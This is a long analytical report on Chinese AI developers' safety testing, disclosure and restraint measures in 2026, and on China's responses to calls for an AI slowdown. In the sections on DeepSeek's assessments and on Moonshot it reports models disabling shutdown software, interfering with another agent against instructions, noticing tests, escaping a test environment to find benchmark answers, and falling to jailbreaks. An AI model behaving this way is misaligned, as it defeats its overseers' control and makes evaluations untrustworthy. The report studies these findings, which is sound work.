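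The companies published little at launch about the scientists' main concerns. Four of the nine launch documents described how safely the model behaved, and only three covered tests of its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological threats. Zhipu's document for GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper evaluation of such dangers. Releases without published evidence about the risks in the scientists' red lines outnumbered those with it by nearly 300 to one.

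For another 16 models, safety results came after release, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Late results are still useful for a model that runs only on the company's servers, because the company can add safeguards or withdraw the model. It can do neither once the weights are open, and a popular model can easily spread in six weeks.

None of this shows that the companies broke the alliance's pledge. They promised to test their models before release and to tell the public about limitations and risks, but not to publish the results of every test. The scientists did not insist on publication either. Under the Venice statement, a developer would satisfy them by showing its evidence to its own country's authorities.

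The companies may well have run tests they never published, or may have filed results with regulators. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks internally, although AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that its latest model could disable software meant to shut it down.

When a company says it has run tests that nobody else has seen, outsiders cannot give it much credit, because a company that had run none could say the same. Filings with regulators would be better evidence if the regulators asked about dangers such as pathogens and loss of control. But China's official standards put political content first, so a company could file extensive test results that contain very little about those dangers.

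SemiAnalysis stopped counting in mid-September, so its count excludes the system cards of November 2026. Those could raise the share for recent models considerably, since nine launch results in more than five years is a very low base.

### CAICT's tests

The state has tested some of the companies' models itself. CAICT published its first safety evaluations in April 2024, according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, and has updated them more regularly than the organisations behind two other Chinese safety benchmarks have updated theirs. Companies take part voluntarily, and the industry alliance helps recruit them.

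The two models that CAICT rated as high risk in July 2025 had done badly in tests of how safely models handle computer code. A model with this rating might write programs full of security holes or agree to write malicious ones. These are serious faults, but the rating does not mean that CAICT thought the model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon.

Other results from that year summarised by ChinAI also had more to do with the older meanings of anquan. CAICT and Ant Group, a financial technology company, examined DeepSeek's R1 and found sensitive content in 6% of its reasoning processes, which they called a new type of "content security risk". CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content at three times its usual rate when testers tried to provoke it.

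Concordia AI notes that the results CAICT published in 2025 were narrower than its original plan, covering only hallucinations and the security of coding models. In February 2026, CAICT released a much broader benchmark that includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Two CAICT experts, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, had signed the scientists' statement on deceptive AI seven months earlier. Nothing proves that the statement led to the new tests, but this is one of the few cases in which people who signed a dialogue statement work for an organization that later began testing for the dangers described in it.

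So far the new benchmark is mostly a plan. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the added risks.

The government is increasingly interested in testing, but not always the kind the scientists want. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the authorities were building a safety benchmark for large models that would address problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. A company could score well on both without testing for any of the dangers in the red lines.

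### How Western companies compare

Not all Western developers have done well either. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index* rated eight companies and found a substantial gap between the top three and the rest. The other five were Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and two American companies, Meta and xAI.

The institute found that companies across the lower group disclosed too little about their risk assessments, had incomplete safety frameworks, and lacked measures such as a whistleblower protection policy. It saw promise in recent steps by some of them. It also criticized Anthropic, one of the top three, for leaving out of its latest risk assessment a trial to measure how much its model would help people carry out dangerous tasks.

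Companies score higher on an index of this kind when they tell outsiders what they do, so one that tests its models carefully in private will score lower than it deserves. The institute also campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence. But neither point explains why Meta and xAI were rated about as low as the Chinese companies, which makes it hard to attribute the low ratings to a Western misunderstanding of China.

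The Seoul commitments allow a more direct comparison because signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025. AI Frontiers calls compliance patchy worldwide and says none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments.

Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, including three from China. METR's list of companies with published safety policies allows a rough comparison, although it dates from ten months after the deadline. It names 12 companies, none of them Chinese. Even if all 12 were signatories, at least five of the 17 non-Chinese signatories had still not published a policy. Most of the 17 may have kept their promise to publish one, but Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had not.

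The Western companies that published frameworks committed themselves to thresholds, and outsiders could check what they wrote against those promises. Foreign readers have had much less to check from the Chinese companies, and can easily mistake the scientists' detailed requests for company commitments. The London statement explains more fully when a developer should delay a release than anything DeepSeek or Alibaba promised in 2024, but neither company has agreed to it.

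Zhipu has done more since then. In August 2026 it released GLM-5.3 in stages because of the risk of misuse, and offered to help open-source maintainers look for weaknesses in their code. The newsletter Inferential Gap argues that this is a real expansion of Zhipu's safety work, now that the company has more capable models and more money, and that outsiders should give credit for such steps so that other companies follow.

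That seems fair, especially as the staged release at least delayed Zhipu. But the framework for open-weight models that Zhipu helped to write probably does not count as the one it promised in Seoul, because it appeared 21 months after the deadline and does not bind Zhipu itself.

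## Outside tests and withheld capabilities

Between August and November 2026, five of the nine companies took safety measures beyond what the industry alliance's pledge required. Some paid or allowed outsiders to test a model, and others withheld a capability or a set of weights.

| Company and model | What the company did | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro 0813 | Paid Concordia AI to assess the model for five kinds of severe risk | About fifteen weeks after release |
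| Tencent, Hy4 | Had two outside firms test the model and limited its security training to defence | Before release |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Removed material on cyberattacks from the training data | Before release |
| Zhipu, GLM-5.3 | Reviewed the model's security, then released the weights in stages | Before the weights were public |
| Alibaba, latest flagship | Added guardrails and kept a more powerful version closed | The closed version's weights remain unreleased |

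Signing a pledge requires almost nothing of a company, whereas each of these measures took at least a little money or time, limited what the company could offer, or caused it some embarrassment. But a measure is strong evidence of concern about safety only if a company without that concern would not have found it worth the sacrifice. All five could also have helped a company attract customers, reassure a regulator or keep up with a rival. Even a measure taken out of sincere concern is relevant to whether the scientists speak for the company only if something connects the measure to them.

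### DeepSeek's paid assessment

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, to assess V4 Pro 0813, the August 2026 version of its flagship model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) explains that Concordia designed and ran the tests and drew its own conclusions. DeepSeek had no say over the findings, and the two sides agreed the payment in advance so that it would not depend on them.

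Those terms deal with the most obvious objection to a paid test. But Concordia also works as a consultancy, and a firm that hopes for more commissions has a reason to be lenient even when its fee is fixed. It also has ties to Zhipu, a competitor of DeepSeek. Three Zhipu employees helped write the framework for open-weight models that Concordia published the same month, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was one of the models it compared with DeepSeek's. The findings show no obvious favouritism towards either company.

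Concordia examined five areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It used black-box tests, in which testers send requests to a model over the internet and see only its responses. It ran them with and without guardrails, the extra protections a developer can place around a model on its own servers. For comparison, it used GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the version of V4 Pro that DeepSeek had released in April.

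In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the best closed and open-weight models. It could help a user find and exploit a software weakness but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might make certain laboratory problems easier to solve. It knew a good deal of chemistry but did not match the strongest models. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's.

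These results are reassuring about the model, but they are poor evidence of what DeepSeek intended. A model can be bad at hacking because its developer deliberately limited it or because its developer is behind. DeepSeek presumably wanted V4 Pro to be better at chemistry than it is.

The improvement since April is more informative, because a model does not usually learn to refuse dangerous requests unless somebody trains it to. Concordia found the August version substantially safer and much more likely to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, though still clearly worse at this than the other models. The April version was a low baseline, since *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that attackers with little skill could get past its safeguards almost every time.

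The August version's safeguards were also vulnerable to adaptive jailbreaks, in which an attacker keeps adjusting attempts to trick the model after each failure. In Concordia's tests, these attacks lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

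On loss of control, Concordia found that the model had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over a long period. It interfered with attempts to shut it down in some tests, but much less often when guardrails were in place. Concordia advises caution about these results because the model frequently detected that it was being tested, especially in the shutdown tests. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or may just act out an artificial story.

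V4 Pro's weights are open, so anyone can download the model, run it without the guardrails on DeepSeek's servers, and retrain it. A black-box test cannot measure what the model could do after such changes. The assessment therefore probably understates the danger by the standard of Concordia's own framework with Zhipu, which covers what a well-resourced attacker could do.

The assessment also came too late to affect the release. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) gives August 13 as the date the weights appeared on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Concordia published its findings in the last week of November, after DeepSeek had released a newer model, V4.1 Flash. Even an alarming result could have changed only DeepSeek's own service and its next model.

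DeepSeek paid for the assessment, attached its name to it and agreed not to interfere. The fee was probably trivial compared with the cost of training a model, and the assessment caused no delay. The main downside for DeepSeek was the risk of a bad result with its name attached. That risk was smaller than it looks, because Concordia needed no special access. It already runs a public platform that monitors the risks of frontier models, so it could have run similar tests without asking.

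A company with no particular interest in safety might have done the same, because after the April version's public failure DeepSeek had a good chance of getting a favourable comparison. It may also have had European regulators in mind. "Systemic risk" is the European Union's legal term for the dangers of the most capable models, whose developers have extra duties under the law. In 2026 the European AI Office chose Concordia as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators of such models should have. A Concordia report under that title would be useful to show a European official.

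Publicity seems a less likely motive. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company did not respond when the *South China Morning Post* asked about the assessment. A firm that had paid for the assessment to impress people would probably have replied, although DeepSeek seldom talks to the press about anything.

The assessment also included tests for loss of control, but Concordia designed it, and DeepSeek may have accepted Concordia's usual list. Liang Wenfeng did not mention loss of control in the published answers from his investor meeting. If DeepSeek had asked for those tests, that would be some evidence that he was interested in the subject even though he didn't mention it.

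That list connects the assessment to the scientists. Concordia wrote the Shanghai framework with Zhou Bowen's laboratory in 2025, and the framework covers nearly the same dangers. Zhou and Xue Lan also took part in Concordia's safety forum in Shanghai in the summer of 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter. The scientists' ideas about what to test for have therefore been applied to a DeepSeek model, but nothing public suggests that any of them persuaded DeepSeek to commission the test. Their influence would be much clearer if DeepSeek used the framework's yellow and red lines to decide whether to release its next model.

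### The October tests of DeepSeek

A month before Concordia's assessment, another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, published tests of a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017. Fangcun calls itself an independent safety organisation and draws its core members from Tsinghua. It ran 34 evaluations to test whether an agent built on the model would exceed a user's instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people.

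Fangcun told AsiaOne that DeepSeek had given it no money, free computing or private access. Fangcun used the public interface between October 4 and October 25. The model came out only on October 17, so Fangcun may have spent the earlier days on the older versions it used for comparison.

The new model did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including ones involving blackmail and dangerous tools. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software 39% of the time, compared with 2% when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. During another long task, it stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Fangcun's researchers attributed this to a "drive to finish the job" rather than to anything like a wish to survive. They also noticed, as Concordia did, that the model often appeared to detect that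 it was being tested.

A user may learn as much about DeepSeek's models from Fangcun's work as from Concordia's. But Fangcun's work is not evidence of DeepSeek's intentions, because DeepSeek did nothing to bring it about. The same is true of a study Thorbecke mentions, in which a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found early, measurable components of loss of control. Researchers can run such tests on any open-weight model, whatever its developer thinks about safety.

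DeepSeek's response would be more revealing. The company now has similar findings about shutdown from two Chinese groups, one of which it paid. An explicit instruction nearly eliminated the behaviour in Fangcun's tests, so at least part of the problem looks easy to fix. If the next DeepSeek model still disables its shutdown software as often, the company will have known about the problem and not made it a priority.

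### Tencent's system card

Tencent brought in outside testers earlier. It launched Hy4 on November 4 and promised that the weights and system cards would follow "in the coming days" (Tencent, 2026). The 81-page card it published includes independent evaluations of frontier risks, the severe harms that the most capable models might cause or make easier. Thorbecke calls Tencent the first major Chinese AI company to publish such a document. Two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, did the evaluations, and Stan reports that they worked with Tencent to test Hy4 before its release.

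Tests are more useful before release than after, particularly for an open-weight model. A bad result could have led Tencent to retrain Hy4 or keep the weights private, so by arranging the tests it accepted some risk to its timetable. The scientists have asked for pre-release testing since their Shanghai statement of July 2025, and in London they asked for a delay if the results warranted one.

Publishing the card also had drawbacks for Tencent. It gave competitors and critics 81 pages to search for weaknesses, and if Tencent's next model arrives without a card, or with one that omits the outside tests, people will notice and ask why. Until recently, a Chinese company could publish no safety results without seeming unusual, since SemiAnalysis found them for only 3.6% of the 857 releases it counted up to mid-September.

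Fangcun's position is a little awkward because it published criticisms of a DeepSeek model a week before Tencent launched Hy4, a competitor. There is no sign that this affected its work on either model. But few organisations in China can do these tests, and if they all end up working for some developers while criticising others, readers will have to check who the tester's clients were at the time of each report.

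Tencent might have published the card even if it did not care about safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely publish system cards, and a company that wants foreign developers to build on its model has a reason to do the same. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, is in charge of the model and knows the practice well because he came from OpenAI. He also graduated from the programme that Andrew Yao founded at Tsinghua, which connects the scientists to the card, but his time at OpenAI explains the card more directly.

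### Leaving hacking out of the training data

Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that Tencent also restricted Hy4's security training to "defensive" content, filtering out material on exploit development (writing programs that take advantage of a flaw), reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished code) and penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission). Chang's *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (2026) reports that the limits were also meant to reduce the risk of harmful biological research.

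Filtering training data suits open-weight models because restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing refusals. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, calls strict filtering one of the most promising safeguards for open-weight models because undoing it often takes much more computing power. The institute found that filtering worked well on protein models, though it did not necessarily survive later training meant to reverse it. Hacking may be different, but there is plenty of public material on it that somebody could use to try to reverse the filtering.

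The filter hurts defenders, who use two of the three skills that Tencent removed. Security teams take malicious software apart to see what it does, and hire penetration testers to find weak points before criminals do. Yao has made a similar argument. Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026), a Swedish digest of other outlets' reports, relays his account of an attack on Hugging Face. He said American closed models refused to analyse the attackers' commands, so the platform used an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to read its logs.

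Yao concluded that the industry needs a mix of open and closed models, and that everyone should proceed carefully. He thought attack and defence were harder to separate in biology than in cybersecurity. These views are much closer to the scientists' than anything he said at the AGI-Next conference in January, where he treated self-improvement as an engineering matter.

Tencent's main customers probably lost little from Hy4 being bad at writing exploits, since work such as helping a bank with a portfolio doesn't require that skill. Tencent presents Hy4 in its launch statement as a tool for office work, finance, game development and scientific research. In the company's own blind comparison on financial tasks, Hy4 scored 3.04, ahead of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 2.97 and the latest models from Moonshot and Zhipu at 2.68 each.

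Tencent gave up hacking ability but pressed ahead with recursive self-improvement, the capability that worries Yao's old teacher most. According to the same launch statement, Hy4 is moving into the next stage of self-improvement and has already optimised the systems used to train smaller models with the same design. Tencent may well keep people in charge of the process, as the Beijing red lines require. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* reports that the team wants its next model to be much larger.

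Moonshot had made a similar cut eleven or twelve days earlier and published figures. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) describes an in-house test in which models try to exploit real software flaws. A version of K3.1 Pro that Moonshot trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

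The cuts doubled the share of tasks K3 failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model's score still rose by 47.7 percentage points, compared with the 57.2 that training would have added without the cuts. Moonshot therefore kept more than four-fifths of the new hacking ability and released a model far more dangerous in this respect than the one before it.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models could do. It measured DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, another open model, at 85.7%. K3.1 Pro would have been better at hacking than V4.1 Flash without the cuts, and was slightly worse with them, so an attacker who could already download DeepSeek's model gained little from Moonshot's. But if each developer promises only to stay below the best open model, the limit rises whenever one of them ignores the rule.

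K3.1 Pro does not seem to have lost much that programmers pay for. Moonshot reported a score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra. But the company paid for a second version of the model, or at least for part of its training, to measure the effect of the cuts. That is a real expense for a company short of chips, and Moonshot could have announced the cuts without measuring them.

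Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's explanation frank but points out that it appeared in a launch post rather than a technical report, before outsiders had the weights. Moonshot had not named an outside tester comparable to Tencent's. Unlike most safety claims, though, this one could be partly checked once the weights were public, because outsiders could measure how well the released version hacks.

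Moonshot had its own reasons to want a reputation for restraint. In July the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips. In August K3 drew attention for breaking out of a closed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, measured K3's ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack, and the British institute took part. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* relates K3's weak results to another American accusation, that Moonshot had trained K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would have had few examples of hacking to learn from. If that explains K3's weakness, the weakness was an accident, and K3.1 Pro was the first Kimi model for which Moonshot had to decide how much hacking ability to release.

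AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes the decision as coming amid growing fear about autonomous AI and hacking. The scientists are less likely to have influenced it. Nobody from Moonshot signed any of the first four dialogue statements, and a few months earlier its technicians had told visitors that safety research was overrated. That remark was about superintelligence, though, and an engineer can think superintelligence is remote and still worry about hackers in the near future. A company can evidently do part of what the scientists ask without sharing the fear behind their requests.

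The London statement's advice on filtering training data was about biology, whereas Moonshot's cuts were to hacking. For cyberattacks, the scientists wanted agreed thresholds, but Moonshot set its own limit based on a rival's score.

### Weights that Zhipu and Alibaba held back

Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights rather than limiting the model's capabilities. According to Thorbecke, it conducted security reviews before releasing the weights in stages. A staged release lets a developer watch how people use a model on the developer's own servers, and stop before the weights are public if something goes wrong. It also gives defenders time to repair flaws that the model can find.

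Delay hurts an open-weight developer because its influence depends on how many people build on its model, and rivals release new ones every few weeks. Zhipu could offset some of this loss because anyone who wants the model before the weights are out has to use the company's own paid service. A purely commercial firm might therefore also want a short delay. Zhipu's offer to help open-source maintainers find flaws is harder to explain by commercial motives, although it is good publicity.

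Of the five measures, Zhipu's is the one most plausibly connected to the scientists. Its founder and its chief executive both signed dialogue statements, and four months before the release the London group had asked for early access for defenders and extra care with open weights. But none of the known London signatories is from Zhipu, and the company may have been copying Anthropic and OpenAI, which earlier in 2026 had also given defenders early access to their models that were strongest at hacking.

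Alibaba's measures are the weakest evidence. The company announced new guardrails for its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. The guardrails may be useful, but any that are separate from the model itself don't apply when people run it on their own machines.

A closed model cannot spread to attackers the way an open one can, but a company would also keep its best model closed if it wanted to charge for it. Alibaba sells access to models through its cloud business, and it had already kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, before the recent alarm about AI and hacking. Commercial motives are enough to explain its decision, which would be stronger evidence of concern about safety if Alibaba had previously released its top models openly and then stopped.

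### Why the measures came in the autumn of 2026

The scientists began asking developers for audits and safeguards in October 2023. Nearly three years later, several companies acted within about three months of one another. It seems unlikely that the scientists suddenly became more persuasive, so a more recent cause probably explains the timing.

One candidate is the series of AI-driven cyberattacks that Reuters gives as the background to Hy4. Another is uncertainty about the Chinese government. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against control. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source but also told his audience to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Some observers have expected a crackdown on open weights since early 2025. In October China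 introduced new export controls on AI, and Concordia AI assured readers of its newsletter that these did not mean the end of open-weight models.

Companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek have built their reputations abroad on open weights, so they have a strong interest in persuading officials that open releases can be safe. Modestly reducing their models' hacking ability is a small sacrifice if it keeps such releases legal. On this account, the companies are responding to what they expect the state to do, and the scientists matter mainly because they advise the state.

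A more charitable explanation is that, until 2026, the best open models may not have been dangerous enough to justify the effort. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's exploit tasks, and its successor would have solved nine-tenths. A company that had always planned to act once its models became dangerous would have waited until about now, but so would one that cared only about regulators. The scientists want precautions that depend on a model's abilities, so a late start does not prove that a company ignored them.

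The two explanations predict different behaviour if the pressure eases. For example, if Beijing firmly backed open weights and a rival won customers with a model that kept all its hacking skills, a company that had removed such skills to satisfy officials would have little reason to do so again.

The signatures on the scientists' dialogue statements did not predict which companies would act. Of the five that did, only Zhipu had employees who signed any of the first four statements. ByteDance and StepFun each had a signatory, but neither appears in Thorbecke's roundup of recent measures. Concordia AI did report in its newsletter in October that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. The roundup is a columnist's selection, not a full survey, and nine companies are too few for statistics. But anyone who had used the signatures in 2025 to guess which developers would pay for outside tests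 or cut back a model's abilities would have picked Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun, and missed both companies that brought in outside testers.

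## Who answered for China in September 2026

In September 2026, China's government, safety-concerned scientists and AI companies had a rare reason to speak about the same thing at the same time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the world's leading laboratories to slow down, and eleven days later the UN Security Council met to discuss the dangers of frontier AI.

| Date | What happened | Who responded from China |
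|---|---|---|
| September 8 | American agencies accused Chinese developers of copying American models | The foreign ministry |
| September 12 | Amodei proposed a slowdown | The foreign and commerce ministries and state media, and by October 8 a chairman of Huawei |
| September 20 | American and Chinese officials discussed AI in New York | Vice-Premier He Lifeng |
| September 23 | The Security Council met on frontier AI | China's ambassador to the UN |

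### Amodei's essay and the ministries

Amodei wrote that leading laboratories "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), a long article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Elon Musk agreed within hours and Sam Altman soon after. Amodei also wanted the United States and other countries to try to bring China under similar limits.

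In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to keep China behind. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he opposed selling advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and wanted action against smuggling and against Chinese use of data centres abroad. This is compatible with his call for a slowdown from an American point of view, because a country with a secure lead can slow down with less risk. But making both requests gave Chinese officials an easy reason to reject the whole essay.

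On September 14 the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI. Global Times reports that he was answering a question about Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) describes his reply as a response to the call for chip restrictions, and AP's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presents it as a defence against American curbs. These accounts suggest that Guo was objecting to efforts to hold China back rather than giving China's verdict on slowing down AI. The commerce ministry also criticised Amodei's essay, according to Stan.

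So Guo's remark is weak evidence of whether the government thinks AI is developing too fast. On the same day, Chinese authorities published the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns about recursive self-improvement. The next day, the foreign ministry said that China takes the risks of AI seriously and wants the technology to remain controllable.

A slowdown would also affect a country that is behind differently from one that is ahead. Suppose Chinese models are a hypothetical six months behind American ones and every laboratory halves its pace. The gap in ability stays the same, but Chinese developers now need twelve months to reach the current American level. An official who genuinely feared losing control of AI could still object to that, especially if the chip restrictions stayed in place.

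### The argument in state media

Global Times accused the American companies of trying to protect their lead. Zhang Xiaorong, director of a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that they wanted to turn a temporary advantage into lasting barriers for others. The article pointed out that the essay appeared a day after news that Anthropic planned to go public and might raise $100 billion. It added that Anthropic was still buying huge amounts of computing power and had not slowed its own work.

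In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quoted experts who believed that Americans for and against an AI slowdown shared the aim of containing China.

Comparing a company's words with its conduct is a good test, and the right one for Chinese companies too. But the test is less damaging to Amodei than Global Times suggests, because he was asking for a joint slowdown. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to rivals that carry on. Anthropic's conduct would reveal much more if its rivals agreed to slow down and it then refused.

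Another of the newspaper's analysts, Liu Dian of Fudan University, objected that safety tests, outside audits and compliance rules would burden latecomers more than the leaders. But Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin asked for registration and audits at the first scientist dialogue in 2023, and the Shanghai statement of 2025 asked governments to require evaluations. Liu may well be right, in which case prominent Chinese scientists have spent three years asking for rules that would hold back Chinese companies.

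The scientists are therefore an uncertain guide to the state's position as well as the companies'. The newspaper published an argument against more testing, whereas a foreign official relying on the Shanghai statement would have expected Chinese state media to welcome calls for it, even from an American.

### What Chinese scientists and executives said

None of the analysts mentioned above is among the seven leading scientists. It is unclear whether any of the seven answered Amodei in September, and finding out would take a proper search of their Chinese lectures, interviews and posts. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin could have supported a slowdown without contradicting themselves, since less than a year earlier they had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, a more drastic demand. But what the essay itself said about chips would have made it much harder for a Chinese academic to endorse, so if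 they kept quiet, that would not show that they had changed their minds.

Gao Wen, a senior Chinese scientist with a different view, gave a clear answer on December 2. He directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *South China Morning Post* report that he told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". He opposed restrictions that would hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another" and thought regulation should concentrate on making systems trustworthy. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) also reports that Chinese experts rejected the slowdown and preferred to pursue innovation and safety together.

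Tsinghua, where four of the seven scientists work, was one of the forum's three hosts. *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), a report on the day by the state news agency Xinhua, does not mention the slowdown. It quotes Harry Shum, who chairs the council of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, as saying that the question about AI has moved from what it can do to what it should do.

Gao would have been a better guide than Yao to the pace of the companies' work, though he had no more authority to speak for them. Zhipu had just assigned most of its new money to self-improvement, and Tencent would soon be planning a much larger model. Scientist dialogues on catastrophic risk attract people who worry about catastrophe, so a foreigner who meets Chinese scientists only there will hear from an unrepresentative group.

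The most direct reply from a Chinese technology executive came from Xu Zhijun, one of the rotating chairmen of Huawei, which makes AI chips and models but is not one of the nine companies. 快科技's *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026) reports that Xu thought people in China probably sensed the risks of AI much less than their American counterparts did. He said Chinese developers should catch up first, and that once their technology was advanced enough for them to perceive the dangers, they would reach the same judgment as the leading American companies.

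Xu's argument resembles what Moonshot's technicians told their visitors in the spring, but he also predicts that Chinese founders will sound more worried as their models approach the frontier. Tang Jie's November warning about self-improving AI fits that prediction, but he is only one founder.

Some of the dangers were already visible in China, which weakens the argument. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had broken out of a closed test environment in August, before Amodei wrote his essay. Huawei also has a commercial reason to favour speed, since a slowdown would probably reduce demand for its chips.

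In 快科技's account, Xu does not say whether Huawei would slow down if everyone else did. An answer to that question is the most useful thing any Chinese executive could have given, because it would help distinguish fear of competitors from a lack of concern or an unwillingness to remain behind. Founders of the nine companies may have addressed the question in Chinese, but of the founders quoted earlier, Tang came closest to answering it when he called for international cooperation.

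### The Security Council meeting

The companies had a chance to speak for themselves on September 23, at a high-level Security Council meeting on AI and international security that France called as the Council's president that month. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. 红星新闻's *联合国安理会将讨论AI安全问题，中美AI巨头公司受邀出席* (2026) reported beforehand that leading AI companies from China and the United States had been invited.

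According to *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week* (Stanciuc, 2026), two people familiar with the plans told Reuters that DeepSeek would brief the council, though probably not through its founder, Liang Wenfeng. They said Moonshot and several other Chinese companies had also been invited. One source warned that the plans could change at the last minute, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot answered Reuters' questions.

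A speech by someone DeepSeek had sent would have provided the kind of evidence that the scientists' signatures do not. The speaker would have been authorized to speak for the company, and foreign governments could have compared the speech with the company's next release.

The two companies do not appear to have spoken. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports remarks by Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs the American platform Hugging Face. Xinhua's Chinese-language report names the same four as the invited speakers. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) names only three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face.

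Neither Xinhua report mentions DeepSeek or Moonshot, so the reports do not show whether the companies declined, withdrew or sent someone who attended without speaking.

The government does not seem to have publicly opposed the idea. Zhang (2026) still expected both companies to speak when the Global Times published *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* that morning, New York time. The article quoted Chinese experts who welcomed their participation and treated it as a sign of China's commitment to global governance. State media were therefore ready to present the companies as representatives of the country.

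That expectation may have discouraged the companies from speaking. If DeepSeek had discussed loss of control, people could have taken its view as China's official position. Its comments on open weights could have looked like a challenge to regulators who had not yet decided their policy on them.

The American accusations are another possible explanation. On September 8 the FBI and two other agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. Two weeks later DeepSeek and Moonshot would have had to speak alongside the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were among those they had allegedly copied.

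That July, several Chinese companies refused to meet a visiting delegation of US congressional advisers. Razdan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that observers saw this as a new Chinese approach to technology diplomacy. Yet a few months earlier, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others had received foreign AI experts at their offices. The companies may be willing to discuss their work with engineers and analysts but not with politicians, either by choice or because Beijing prefers it.

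Travel is a less convincing explanation. Xinhua's photographs show Amodei and Delangue speaking on a screen in the chamber, which suggests they took part by video.

The companies had so many political reasons to stay away that their silence is very weak evidence about their concern for safety. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company serious about catastrophic risk would have spoken 30% of the time and a company that wasn't serious 20% of the time. An observer who initially saw a 30% chance that DeepSeek was serious should lower that only to about 27% after hearing nothing from it.

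### What the Council heard instead

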